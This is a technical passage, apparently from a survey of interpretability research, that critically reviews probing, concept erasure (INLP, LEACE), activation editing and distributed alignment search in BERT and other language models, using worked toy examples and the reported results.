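The result for dependency labels is weak. Elazar and colleagues report that the erasure removes 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions. Accuracy falls by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions instead leaves it at 12.31 per cent, only about 5 points higher than after the erasure. Restoring the labels brings accuracy back to just 73.78 per cent, and Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure also removed unrelated information. In the version with hidden words, the procedure removes 820 directions, more than the activation has, and accuracy is 4.67 per cent after both the erasure and the random removal.

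The test of restoring the label is also easier to pass than it seems. With coarse parts of speech, word prediction accuracy rises to 97.26 per cent, higher than before the erasure, so the label and the retraining together supply something the original output layer lacked. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they could also make up for the loss of other information.

They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation is about 0.09 in magnitude (p = 0.87), but it is based on only six properties, so it would have to reach roughly 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The result also depends on how one scores the probes. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy in the table, but always guessing the most common label would already be right 86.09 per cent of the time. If one subtracts each property's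 baseline from its probe accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction becomes 0.77, which is also not significant with six properties. The phrase boundaries are still a counterexample to the idea that a network uses whatever a probe can read, but the table is not good evidence that decodability and use are unrelated.

### Removing fewer directions

INLP needs many rounds because it removes whatever directions its probes happen to use. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe's success depends on something simpler, the average activation for each label, or class mean. Linear probes can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if all the class means are equal. One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear probe's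 expected loss. If the class means are equal, the probe then receives the same vector every time, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

Making the class means equal is therefore enough to defeat linear probes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a method that does this, called mean projection. With two labels, it computes the difference *v* between the class means and removes that direction with the formula INLP applies to *w*. With more labels, it removes one direction for each label.

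LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Its formula is

r(*h*) = *h* − W⁺PW(*h* − μ)

where μ is the mean activation and W is now a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions that covary with the label in this rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE lowered the rank of the activations (their number of independent dimensions) by 17. INLP lowered it by 360 in the same test, and a probe could still read the tags better than by guessing.

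The guarantee covers linear probes, convex losses and the dataset as a whole. If one number in the activation is always 0 for singular subjects, and for plural subjects is +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both class means are 0, so no linear probe can use the number to reduce its cross-entropy loss. But ranking sentences by this number still puts a plural above a singular 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC when the class means are equal. A nonlinear probe that checks whether the number is zero would get every case right. The property may also remain readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is hidden overall but readable among nurses.

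### Amnesic probing with better erasure

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words after each removal, with its accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets. Accuracy before any removal is again 94.12 per cent.

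| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

The original conclusion still holds for these three properties, since LEACE and mean projection both reduce accuracy more than random removal does. But the effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowers accuracy by 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment, so INLP must have caused most of that loss by removing other information. The order also changes, and fine parts of speech now matter more than dependency labels. When the words are hidden, as they were in the task BERT learned, LEACE lowers accuracy from 56.98 to 48.20 per cent for dependency labels and to 37.60 for fine parts of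 speech, while random removal lowers it by less than half a point.

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP's erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this to mean that INLP can't establish a causal link between these properties and word prediction. But the control was probably too harsh. INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels, and removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional activation leaves nothing. INLP's own directions overlap, so removing them erases less. In the version with hidden words, removing 900 of them lowered the rank by only 440.

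Random removal seems to change the activations too little to be a fair control for the newer methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after each edit, which is 1 if their direction doesn't change. For dependency labels with hidden words, it was 0.97 after random removal, 0.89 after LEACE and 0.81 after mean projection. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from the larger edit rather than from removing the property. A fairer control would remove directions that change the activations by the same amount.

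The rerun leaves out named entities and the two kinds of phrase boundary because the data were not available. The phrase boundaries are the original study's only examples of information that a probe can read but BERT seems not to use, so the better methods have not yet confirmed that finding. The results also come from single runs, though the researchers report that other runs looked similar.

The layer where a property appears to matter most also depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and INLP at layer 6. They also applied LEACE to every layer of larger language models in turn. This raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no measurable effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a study using only that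 method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part-of-speech information.

LEACE may still overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information raised the loss of Pythia 6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while a predictor using only token frequencies would score 2.66. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make the model worse than that predictor. The edits probably also pushed the activations into a range that the later layers had never processed in training.

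### Correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show how erasure can falsely indicate use. Let an activation contain two numbers, *m* and *p*. The later layers use only *m*, and the researcher wants to erase *p*. Even if *p* alone predicts the label perfectly, they prove, a probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes will also give weight to *m*, provided that *m* separates the classes on the cases closest to the boundary. Suppose the probe's weights on (*m*, *p*) are (0.6, 0.8). One round of INLP then replaces *m* by

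0.64*m* − 0.48*p*

A later layer that never depended on *p* now receives a mixture of both. If the network's accuracy falls, amnesic probing will indicate that the network used *p*.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained with the unwanted property held constant, so that the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. In one test, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation was correlated with the correct answer in INLP's own training data, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to guessing. In a synthetic dataset, they could change the property in the text and check whether the prediction moved. When the correlation was moderately strong, stopping INLP early made the classifier depend on the property that INLP was supposed to remove. By the time the classifier's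 accuracy began to fall, changing the property shifted its predicted probability by about 25 per cent, more than before the erasure.

Removing random directions would not reveal this problem, because random directions rarely coincide with *m*. Restoring the label might reveal it, because *p* can replace *m* only to the extent that the two are correlated.

LEACE avoids needless damage, but it still alters quantities correlated with the one being removed. After LEACE, every number in the activation must have zero covariance with the label, so *m* has to change if it is correlated with *p*. Suppose both numbers are +1 or −1, each value equally common, and they agree 80 per cent of the time. LEACE sets *p* to zero and replaces *m* by *m* − 0.6*p*. The later layers then receive 0.4 or −0.4 when the two numbers agreed and 1.6 or −1.6 when they disagreed. The sign of *m* is intact, but a network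 that depends on its size will behave differently. The confounding objection applies again here, because a linear method cannot determine which of two correlated quantities the researcher meant by the label.

### When the network holds two copies

Erasure can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose the toy network still computes *h* = (*z*, *z*, noise) but now outputs sign(h1 + h2). For a singular subject the sum is 2. Setting either h1 or h2 to zero lowers it to 1, and the network still answers "locks". Only setting both to zero brings the sum to 0 and makes the output independent of *z*. A researcher who removed each number separately and counted correct answers would conclude that the network used neither.

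In this case, measuring the sum instead of the final answer would reveal the loss of one copy. Measuring the sum would not help if the network used h2 only when h1 was zero. Removing h2 would then change nothing, and removing h1 would make the network use h2, which has the same value.

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) found that BERT stores information about sentence structure redundantly. The paper estimated how much information BERT's fourth-layer activations contain about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first 384 numbers contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the last 384 contained 2.6, and all 768 together contained only 2.7. Nearly all the information in one half was therefore also in the other, so a probe could learn to use one copy while the later layers use another.

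Their remedy is to apply dropout to the probe's inputs, which forces the probe to rely on every copy of the information. They used these probes to edit activations towards a different reading of an ambiguous sentence. Edits based on ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb, but edits based on the new probes clearly shifted it in the expected direction. The new probes also revealed effects in a version of BERT trained for question answering, where earlier work had found none. However, a probe that relies on every copy may also pick up more properties that only correlate with the target, which makes Kumar and colleagues' problem harder to rule out.

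INLP and LEACE remove every copy of a property that a linear probe can find in an activation, but they miss copies stored in nonlinear form or at other positions in the text. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the layers above. When the input words were left unmasked, these probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their normal accuracy. The later layers must have rebuilt the property from information that the linear probes had missed.

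### Self-repair

The strongest evidence that networks can compensate for a loss comes from studies that delete parts of a network rather than properties. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which might have taught it to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions. The effect appeared across the general text on which the models had trained, but the compensation was incomplete and varied a good deal.

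In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the signal that puts the name in the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs, the lead fell sharply, so these backup heads do compensate for the loss.

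Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Both may have the same activations, and removing either one changes nothing. They differ only once the main component is removed. Their method therefore measures how much a head's importance grows after the main heads are removed. It distinguished the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

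Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that components switch on in response to damage. They studied four language models as they judged statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons per model account for just over half of the total effect. Instead of deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). For a later unit *r*, they describe the contribution to the verdict with a straight line:

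E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r does not depend on the signal, and γ_r is the slope of the unit's response to it. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 later units, and negative in 52 of those 68. These 52 units already counteract the signal in the undamaged model, so they counteract it less when it is weakened, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, though another smooth curve might too.

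Suppose a signal adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit responds to the same signal by subtracting 1.2. Deleting the signal lowers the score by 0.8, less than half of the signal's direct contribution. The two accounts differ on how compensation works, even for the GPT-2 circuit, where Ahmad and colleagues find that seven of the ten heads their intervention can reach fit their equation. On either account, deleting a signal with a large direct effect may change the score only slightly.

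### What an unchanged output can show

Ravichander and colleagues consider a negative result more informative than a positive one. They argue that if a network performs as well as before when a researcher suppresses a property, it doesn't need that property for the task, whereas worse performance may come from damage to something else. This is right if the suppression is complete, but redundancy and backups in the network make that hard to establish. Even if the network can do without the property, it may have been using it before the researcher suppressed it.

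Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not impair its ability to reproduce visible words. When the words were hidden, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.19 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.27. Erasure in the middle layers also lowered accuracy somewhat, most at layer 6 for phrase ends and at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation and make little use of them at the end. The null result for visible words rules out only a sizeable effect of linearly readable phrase boundaries at one layer on one task.

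If erasing a property leaves the output unchanged, this is stronger evidence that the network does not use the property when nonlinear probes cannot find it afterwards, later layers do not rebuild it, and erasing likely backups at the same time also makes no difference. If the output does change, the erasure may have damaged other information, which better erasure methods make less likely. But even with a perfectly clean erasure, we can predict only that the network will get worse at its task, which many kinds of damage would also cause. If we instead change a subject from singular to plural inside the network, we can predict the particular wrong verb it will produce.

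## Changing the probed information to another value

Suppose BERT has to predict the hidden verb in "the boy with the keys locks the door". Erasing grammatical number from its activation for the verb should at most reduce its choice between "locks" and "lock" to chance, which many kinds of damage would also do. If a researcher sets the number to plural instead, BERT should rate "lock" as more likely. Across many sentences, setting the wrong number should push its accuracy below 50 per cent, towards zero. General damage wouldn't be expected to favour the wrong form so consistently. Researchers call this kind of edit a counterfactual intervention, but the name alone doesn't put it on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, which covers counterfactuals.

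Changing the information to another value can also show that a network uses it when deletion does not. In the toy network that outputs sign(h1 + h2), setting h1 to zero did not change the answer for a singular subject. Setting h1 to −4 brings the sum to −3, which changes the answer to "lock". A network that falls back on h2 only when h1 is zero would also answer "lock", because it would still use h1.

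The idea is older than amnesic probing. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read grammatical number (singular or plural) from the internal states of an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes a sentence one word at a time. They then used the probes to adjust those states while the model processed difficult sentences, and its accuracy rose sharply. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than an edit that causes errors, because damaging a model seldom makes it more accurate.

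### Moving an activation across a probe's boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method called AlterRep. It uses the directions that INLP finds by repeated probing, but reverses them where INLP would delete them. Let these directions be w₁, …, w_m, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, with weighted sums that are positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones. Let *h*_N be what remains of the activation without its components along these directions. Then

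*h*(singular) = *h*_N + α Σᵢ |wᵢ · *h*| wᵢ

*h*(plural) = *h*_N − α Σᵢ |wᵢ · *h*| wᵢ

The sign places each component on the chosen side of its probe's boundary, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose there is one direction, and the activation in the agreement sentence has a component of 0.5 along it. In the plural version, that component becomes −0.5 with α = 1 and −2 with α = 4. The rest of the activation stays the same.

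Ravfogel and colleagues tested a subtler property than number. In "the skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause "the officers love" separates the subject "skater" from its verb "is". They hid "is" and edited the activation at that position to indicate that the verb was inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries to find the subject, it should then choose "are", to agree with "officers". They learned the eight directions for the edit from sentences with past-tense verbs such as "welcomed", whose form does not show number, so the edit was unlikely to change number directly.

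The edit had the predicted effect in BERT's middle layers. The wrong verb's share of the two forms' combined probability was about 8 per cent before the edit, and it rose most at layer 7, by 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered this share by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 points on sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. Neither edit made a significant difference when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But even with α = 4, BERT gave the right verb a higher probability on average, so the edited directions account for only part of its prediction.

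Probes could read clause boundaries accurately at every layer, yet only edits at layers 5 to 8 changed the verb as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this as further evidence that networks don't use everything a probe can read. They also urge caution about negative results, because the later layers are nonlinear and may transform an edited activation in ways a linear analysis does not capture.

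### Editing against a nonlinear probe

A nonlinear probe has no fixed direction to reverse. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, therefore applied gradient descent to the activation itself. They freeze the probe *g*, choose the value *z*′ that it should report, and repeatedly move the activation a small step in the direction that most reduces the probe's loss L. In its basic form, each step is

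*h* ← *h* − η ∇L(*g*(*h*), *z*′)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to *h* and η is the step size. In the agreement sentence, *z*′ would be "plural". Once the probe's loss stops improving, the later layers receive the edited activation and the researcher checks which verb they favour.

Tucker and colleagues tested their edits on ambiguous sentences such as "the woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", where the missing word can be "was" or "were" depending on the sentence's structure. The edits therefore moved the model between two valid readings. They used probes that predicted how far apart words are in the grammatical tree. With a three-layer probe, edits towards the plural reading raised the probability of plural verbs in a large version of BERT, at layers 6 to 14 among others. Edits based on probes for a word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. In a BERT trained for question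 answering, the edits changed the probes' outputs, but the model's answers did not follow the intended structure. Tucker and colleagues cautiously suggested that this model might not use syntax. The later probes trained with dropout did find effects in a question-answering BERT, so the earlier edits may have changed only one of several copies of the syntactic information.

Gradient descent may also change the probe's reading without changing anything the network uses. Suppose a linear probe has 768 weights with an average size of 0.05, and its weighted sum is 2, which gives "singular" a probability of 0.88. Shifting each number in the activation by 0.1, in whichever direction lowers the sum, reduces the sum by 0.1 × 768 × 0.05 = 3.84, and the probability of "singular" falls to 0.14. Image recognition researchers call such changes adversarial attacks. A tiny adjustment to every pixel can change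 a classifier's answer while the picture looks the same to a person.

Without a limit, gradient descent can also push an activation far from anything the network normally produces. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, therefore let no number in the activation change by more than ε. Their main method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

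*h*′ = *h* − ε · sgn(∇L(*g*(*h*), *z*′))

(The paper prints a plus sign, but its text describes a step that lowers the loss.) Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any number that has passed the limit back to it. Davies and colleagues chose ε = 0.1. At 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, and below 0.1 only a few predictions changed.

Results from Davies and colleagues suggest that collateral damage remained a problem. They tested BERT on 14 relations between words, such as the one between "laser" and "device". Ideally, a model changes its predictions when an edit removes the relation that the task depends on, and keeps them when an edit targets one of the other 13. The score averages over all 14 edits, so a model that never changed its predictions would get 13/14, or 0.93. BERT scored 0.381, so only 33 to 41 per cent of its top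 predictions stayed the same after edits that should have made no difference. Davies and colleagues attribute such results to reliance on spurious associations between words, but edits that damaged other information would also lower the score. They acknowledge that gradient-based edits are not guaranteed to avoid collateral damage, and that an edited activation may not correspond to any real input.

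### Changing the sentence instead

Editing the input avoids both problems. If a researcher replaces "boy" with "boys", BERT computes the new activations itself. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) do this with ordinary Spanish sentences. When their program changes a noun's gender, it also has to change the words that agree with the noun, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa". It finds these words using the sentence's syntax tree. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 edited sentences correct. Earlier studies filled in templates, which gives tighter control but covers a narrow range of sentences.

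The edited sentences expose confounds in ordinary probes. Probes predicted a noun's gender from an activation meant to summarise the whole sentence, with more than 90 per cent accuracy on unedited text. On a test set that also contained edited sentences, accuracy fell to around 60 per cent, not far above chance. Ordinary text contains clues besides grammatical gender. For example, "gave birth to six babies" normally indicates a feminine subject, but in one edited sentence a man gives birth. Testing probes on edited sentences answers the confounding objection well for properties that a program can change in a sentence.

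Changing the input is a weaker answer to the non-use objection than editing an activation. Changing "boy" to "boys" affects everything the network computes from that word onwards. If BERT then predicts "lock" instead of "locks", it must be responding to the form of the subject, but the experiment does not show which activation carries the number, or whether later layers use what a probe reads there. Only editing that activation can test this, although it is then less certain what else has changed.

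Input edits can, however, provide a check on activation edits. Amini and colleagues averaged the differences between activations from original and edited sentences, and shifted individual activations by that average. They tested the shift without a probe, by comparing the predictions that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, made from the shifted activations with its predictions for the edited sentences. For hidden articles and similar words, the shift reduced the gap between the two sets of probabilities by 86 per cent for gender and 70 per cent for number.

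### Measuring completeness and precision

Canby and colleagues compared six methods of editing activations, using BERT and the agreement task. To score an edit, they use validation probes, classifiers trained separately from the probes that guide the edits. Completeness measures how close a validation probe's output comes to the intended result:

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

Here P̂ is the validation probe's probabilities for singular and plural after the edit, P* is the intended probabilities, and δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the edit should make the subject plural, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". For a removal method, P* is an even split between the *k* possible values, and the formula multiplies δ by *k*/(*k* − 1) to keep the score between 0 and 1. With two values, completeness is 0.2 if the probe still gives "singular"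 a probability of 0.9.

Precision, which Canby and colleagues call selectivity, concerns a property that the edit should leave alone. They use the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys" in the example, when it is not the subject:

precision = 1 − δ(P̂ₑ, Pₑ) / *m*

Pₑ and P̂ₑ are the validation probe's probabilities for this noun before and after the edit, and *m* is the largest change possible from the starting point. If the probability that the noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, precision is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

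reliability = 2 × completeness × precision / (completeness + precision)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that changes nothing gets a low score despite being perfectly precise.

The table shows the results at BERT's last layer, with each method set to the strength at which it was most reliable. RLACE removes a small set of directions chosen to make a linear probe fail, and AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks.

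| Method | Type | Completeness | Precision | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

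In a February 2025 version of their paper, Canby and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable at every layer, and that stronger edits generally increase completeness but reduce precision. They also find that more reliable edits have a greater effect on BERT's behaviour. The nonlinear methods are the most reliable at layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep at layers 10 to 12, which may mean that BERT represents number less linearly in its earlier layers. Methods that set a new value are far more reliable than methods that remove the old one.

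In the abstract of the published version, from December 2025, Canby and colleagues report that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones, and they no longer include the comparison between changing the probed information and removing it. AlterRep's advantage in the last layers may therefore depend on details of the earlier analysis.

BERT normally chooses the right verb in 98.62 per cent of the test sentences, but after AlterRep edits the last layer, at most strengths, it chooses the wrong verb almost every time. Erasing number would be expected to reduce accuracy only to about chance, so this is strong evidence that the output depends on what AlterRep changed. It is weaker evidence that AlterRep changed the number of the subject. BERT's choice of verb agrees with the subject in nearly every sentence, so a last-layer probe labelled "subject number" may be detecting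 the verb form that BERT is about to produce. Reversing that form would reverse the output even if the last layer no longer represented the subject. Canby and colleagues measured behaviour only after last-layer edits, and edits at earlier layers would separate these explanations better.

The link between reliability and behaviour also comes largely from completeness. The gradient-based edits lowered BERT's accuracy most when they were stronger than their most reliable setting. At those higher strengths, they were nearly complete but less precise.

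### Whether removal is to blame

Canby and colleagues use the comparison to defend causal probing, the general practice of using probes to edit activations. Critics such as Kumar and colleagues had tested linear removal methods and drawn wider conclusions. Canby and colleagues reply that the most serious failures belong to removal. INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, yet their reliability is 0.46 and 0.83. The suggested reason is that replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, whereas no English noun has its number removed. (A noun like "sheep" comes close, since its form leaves the number open.)

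The scores only partly support this reply. Kumar and colleagues worried about damage to correlated properties, which precision measures, and both removal methods have higher precision than any of the other four methods. Their low reliability comes entirely from low completeness, which is hard to interpret. About 70 per cent of the test sentences have singular subjects. If an erased activation contained no information the validation probe could use, and the probe's predicted probabilities matched this proportion, completeness would be 0.60 instead of 1. Canby and colleagues defend the even split by arguing that a frozen network cannot learn the proportion from erased activations. But they acknowledge that validation probes may respond poorly to erased activations because the probes were not trained on any. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the information is still there.

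The comparison also includes only two removal methods, leaving out mean projection and LEACE, the more targeted methods that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested. Still, setting a value allows a more precise prediction about behaviour than removing the information does, whichever removal method is best.

### Probes as judges of the edit

These edits are supposed to test whether a network uses the information a probe can read, but researchers rely on another probe to decide whether an edit worked. Suppose a researcher reverses h2 in a singular sentence in the first toy network, which ignores h2. Three validation probes that were perfectly accurate before the edit can now give different completeness scores. A probe that reads h2 gives 1, one that reads h1 gives 0, and one that averages them gives 0.5. The output is still "locks", so a researcher who trusted the probe that reads h2 would wrongly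 conclude that the network does not use number.

Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on 40 per cent of the sentences and the probes that guide the edits on a different 40 per cent, so a validation probe can't learn chance patterns from the other probes' training sentences. They also use the balanced sentences described earlier, so the preceding noun gives no clue to the subject's number. At the last layer, the validation probes are 99.4 per cent accurate for the subject and 88.4 per cent for the other noun. Linear and nonlinear validation probes rank the methods in the same order at each layer.

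The probes are trained on separate data, but they are not fully independent because both learn from activations of the same network. Both may favour a copy of the grammatical number that later layers ignore, or be vulnerable to the same adversarial edit. Balancing the labels removes one confound but not others, such as the verb form that BERT is about to produce. Precision also measures the effect on only one other property. An edit that scrambled tense or the meaning of the verb would still get a perfect score if the probe's reading of "keys" stayed the same.

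The circularity is less serious when the output changes as predicted. If BERT switches from "locks" to "lock" across many sentences and random edits don't have this effect, its later layers have responded to the edit, though it's still uncertain what the edit changed. The circularity matters more when the output stays the same, because a validation probe can't show whether the network doesn't use the property or the edit missed the copy it does use. Researchers can instead copy activations, or learned parts of them, from one sentence into another. They don't need a probe to confirm that an activation BERT computes for "the boys with the keys" is plural.

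## Learning which part of an activation carries a variable

Copying a whole activation from a run on "the boys with the keys" into a run on "the boy with the keys" makes the model treat the subject as plural, but it also carries over every other difference between the two activations. A more specific test would copy only the part that holds grammatical number. Nobody knows in advance which part that is, and it need not be a subset of the activation's 768 numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the part by gradient descent, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

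DAS belongs to causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a simple algorithm describes what a network computes. The researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm describes the network faithfully if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network.

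### Base, source and rotation

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". Its inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false. With rounded weights, it computes

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output means "true". Only the input (1, 1) gives a positive output, 0.08, so the network solves the task. The hypothesised algorithm stores P in a variable V1 and Q in a variable V2, and returns "true" if both are true.

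Suppose the researcher thinks that h1 carries V1. They can test this with (0, 1) as the base input, which the network will process, and (1, 1) as the source input, which supplies the new value. In the algorithm, giving V1 its source value turns "false and true" into "true and true", so the answer becomes "true". In the network, copying h1 from the source raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means "false". Copying h2 instead also leaves the answer at "false".

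The activation does contain V1, but spread over both numbers. The weighted sum 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1 for every input, so V1 lies along the direction *d* = (0.94, 0.34). Patching along a direction of length 1 replaces only the activation's component in that direction:

*h*(patched) = *h*(base) + [*d* · *h*(source) − *d* · *h*(base)] *d*

Here *d* · *h* is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the patch adds *d* to the base activation and gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, which counts as "true", as the algorithm predicts.

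In a larger network, the researcher has to search for such directions. DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same vector in new coordinates. It takes the first *k* coordinates from the source run and the rest from the base run, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines the answer the patched network should give. Gradient descent adjusts R to make that answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

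### Training on behaviour instead of labels

DAS seems to answer the non-use objection directly, because its score depends on the network's output after the patch. In the toy network that outputs sign(h1), patching h2 never changes the output. If base and source have the same number half the time, h2 therefore gets an IIA of 50 per cent, however accurately a probe decodes number from it, while h1 gets 100 per cent. Like other methods that patch between sentences, DAS also needs no validation probe.

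Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. A person might compare each pair separately and then check whether the two results agree. In the network's first layer, DAS found parts that behave like these two intermediate results, with an IIA of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60. The researchers then searched within the part for "the first two objects match" for a smaller part that holds the first object's identity. The result was no better than chance, which suggests that the network had computed the comparison rather than just storing the objects.

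A second experiment, on a version of BERT, gave a less flattering result. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But this part of the activation could be split into representations of the individual words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that point in the network, BERT seems to have stored the two words and not the relation between them. Perfect IIA therefore doesn't guarantee that the researcher has named the variable correctly, which is the confounding objection again. (All these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train R.)

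### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a learned patch can produce the right behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has three neurons. For an input *x*, the network computes

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = *x*

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also holds *x*, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it were not. The table shows the results when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

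| Part copied from the source | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the component along the chosen direction is 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source. Multiplying the difference, 2.83, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which is added to the base activation. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although h3 is still 1.

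The two runs differ only in h1, which doesn't affect the output, so copying both neurons in full has no effect. But the patch writes half of that difference into h2, which does affect the output. The direction meets the requirements of both a probe and an intervention, but through different neurons: its value varies with the input because of h1, and changing that value changes the output because of h2.

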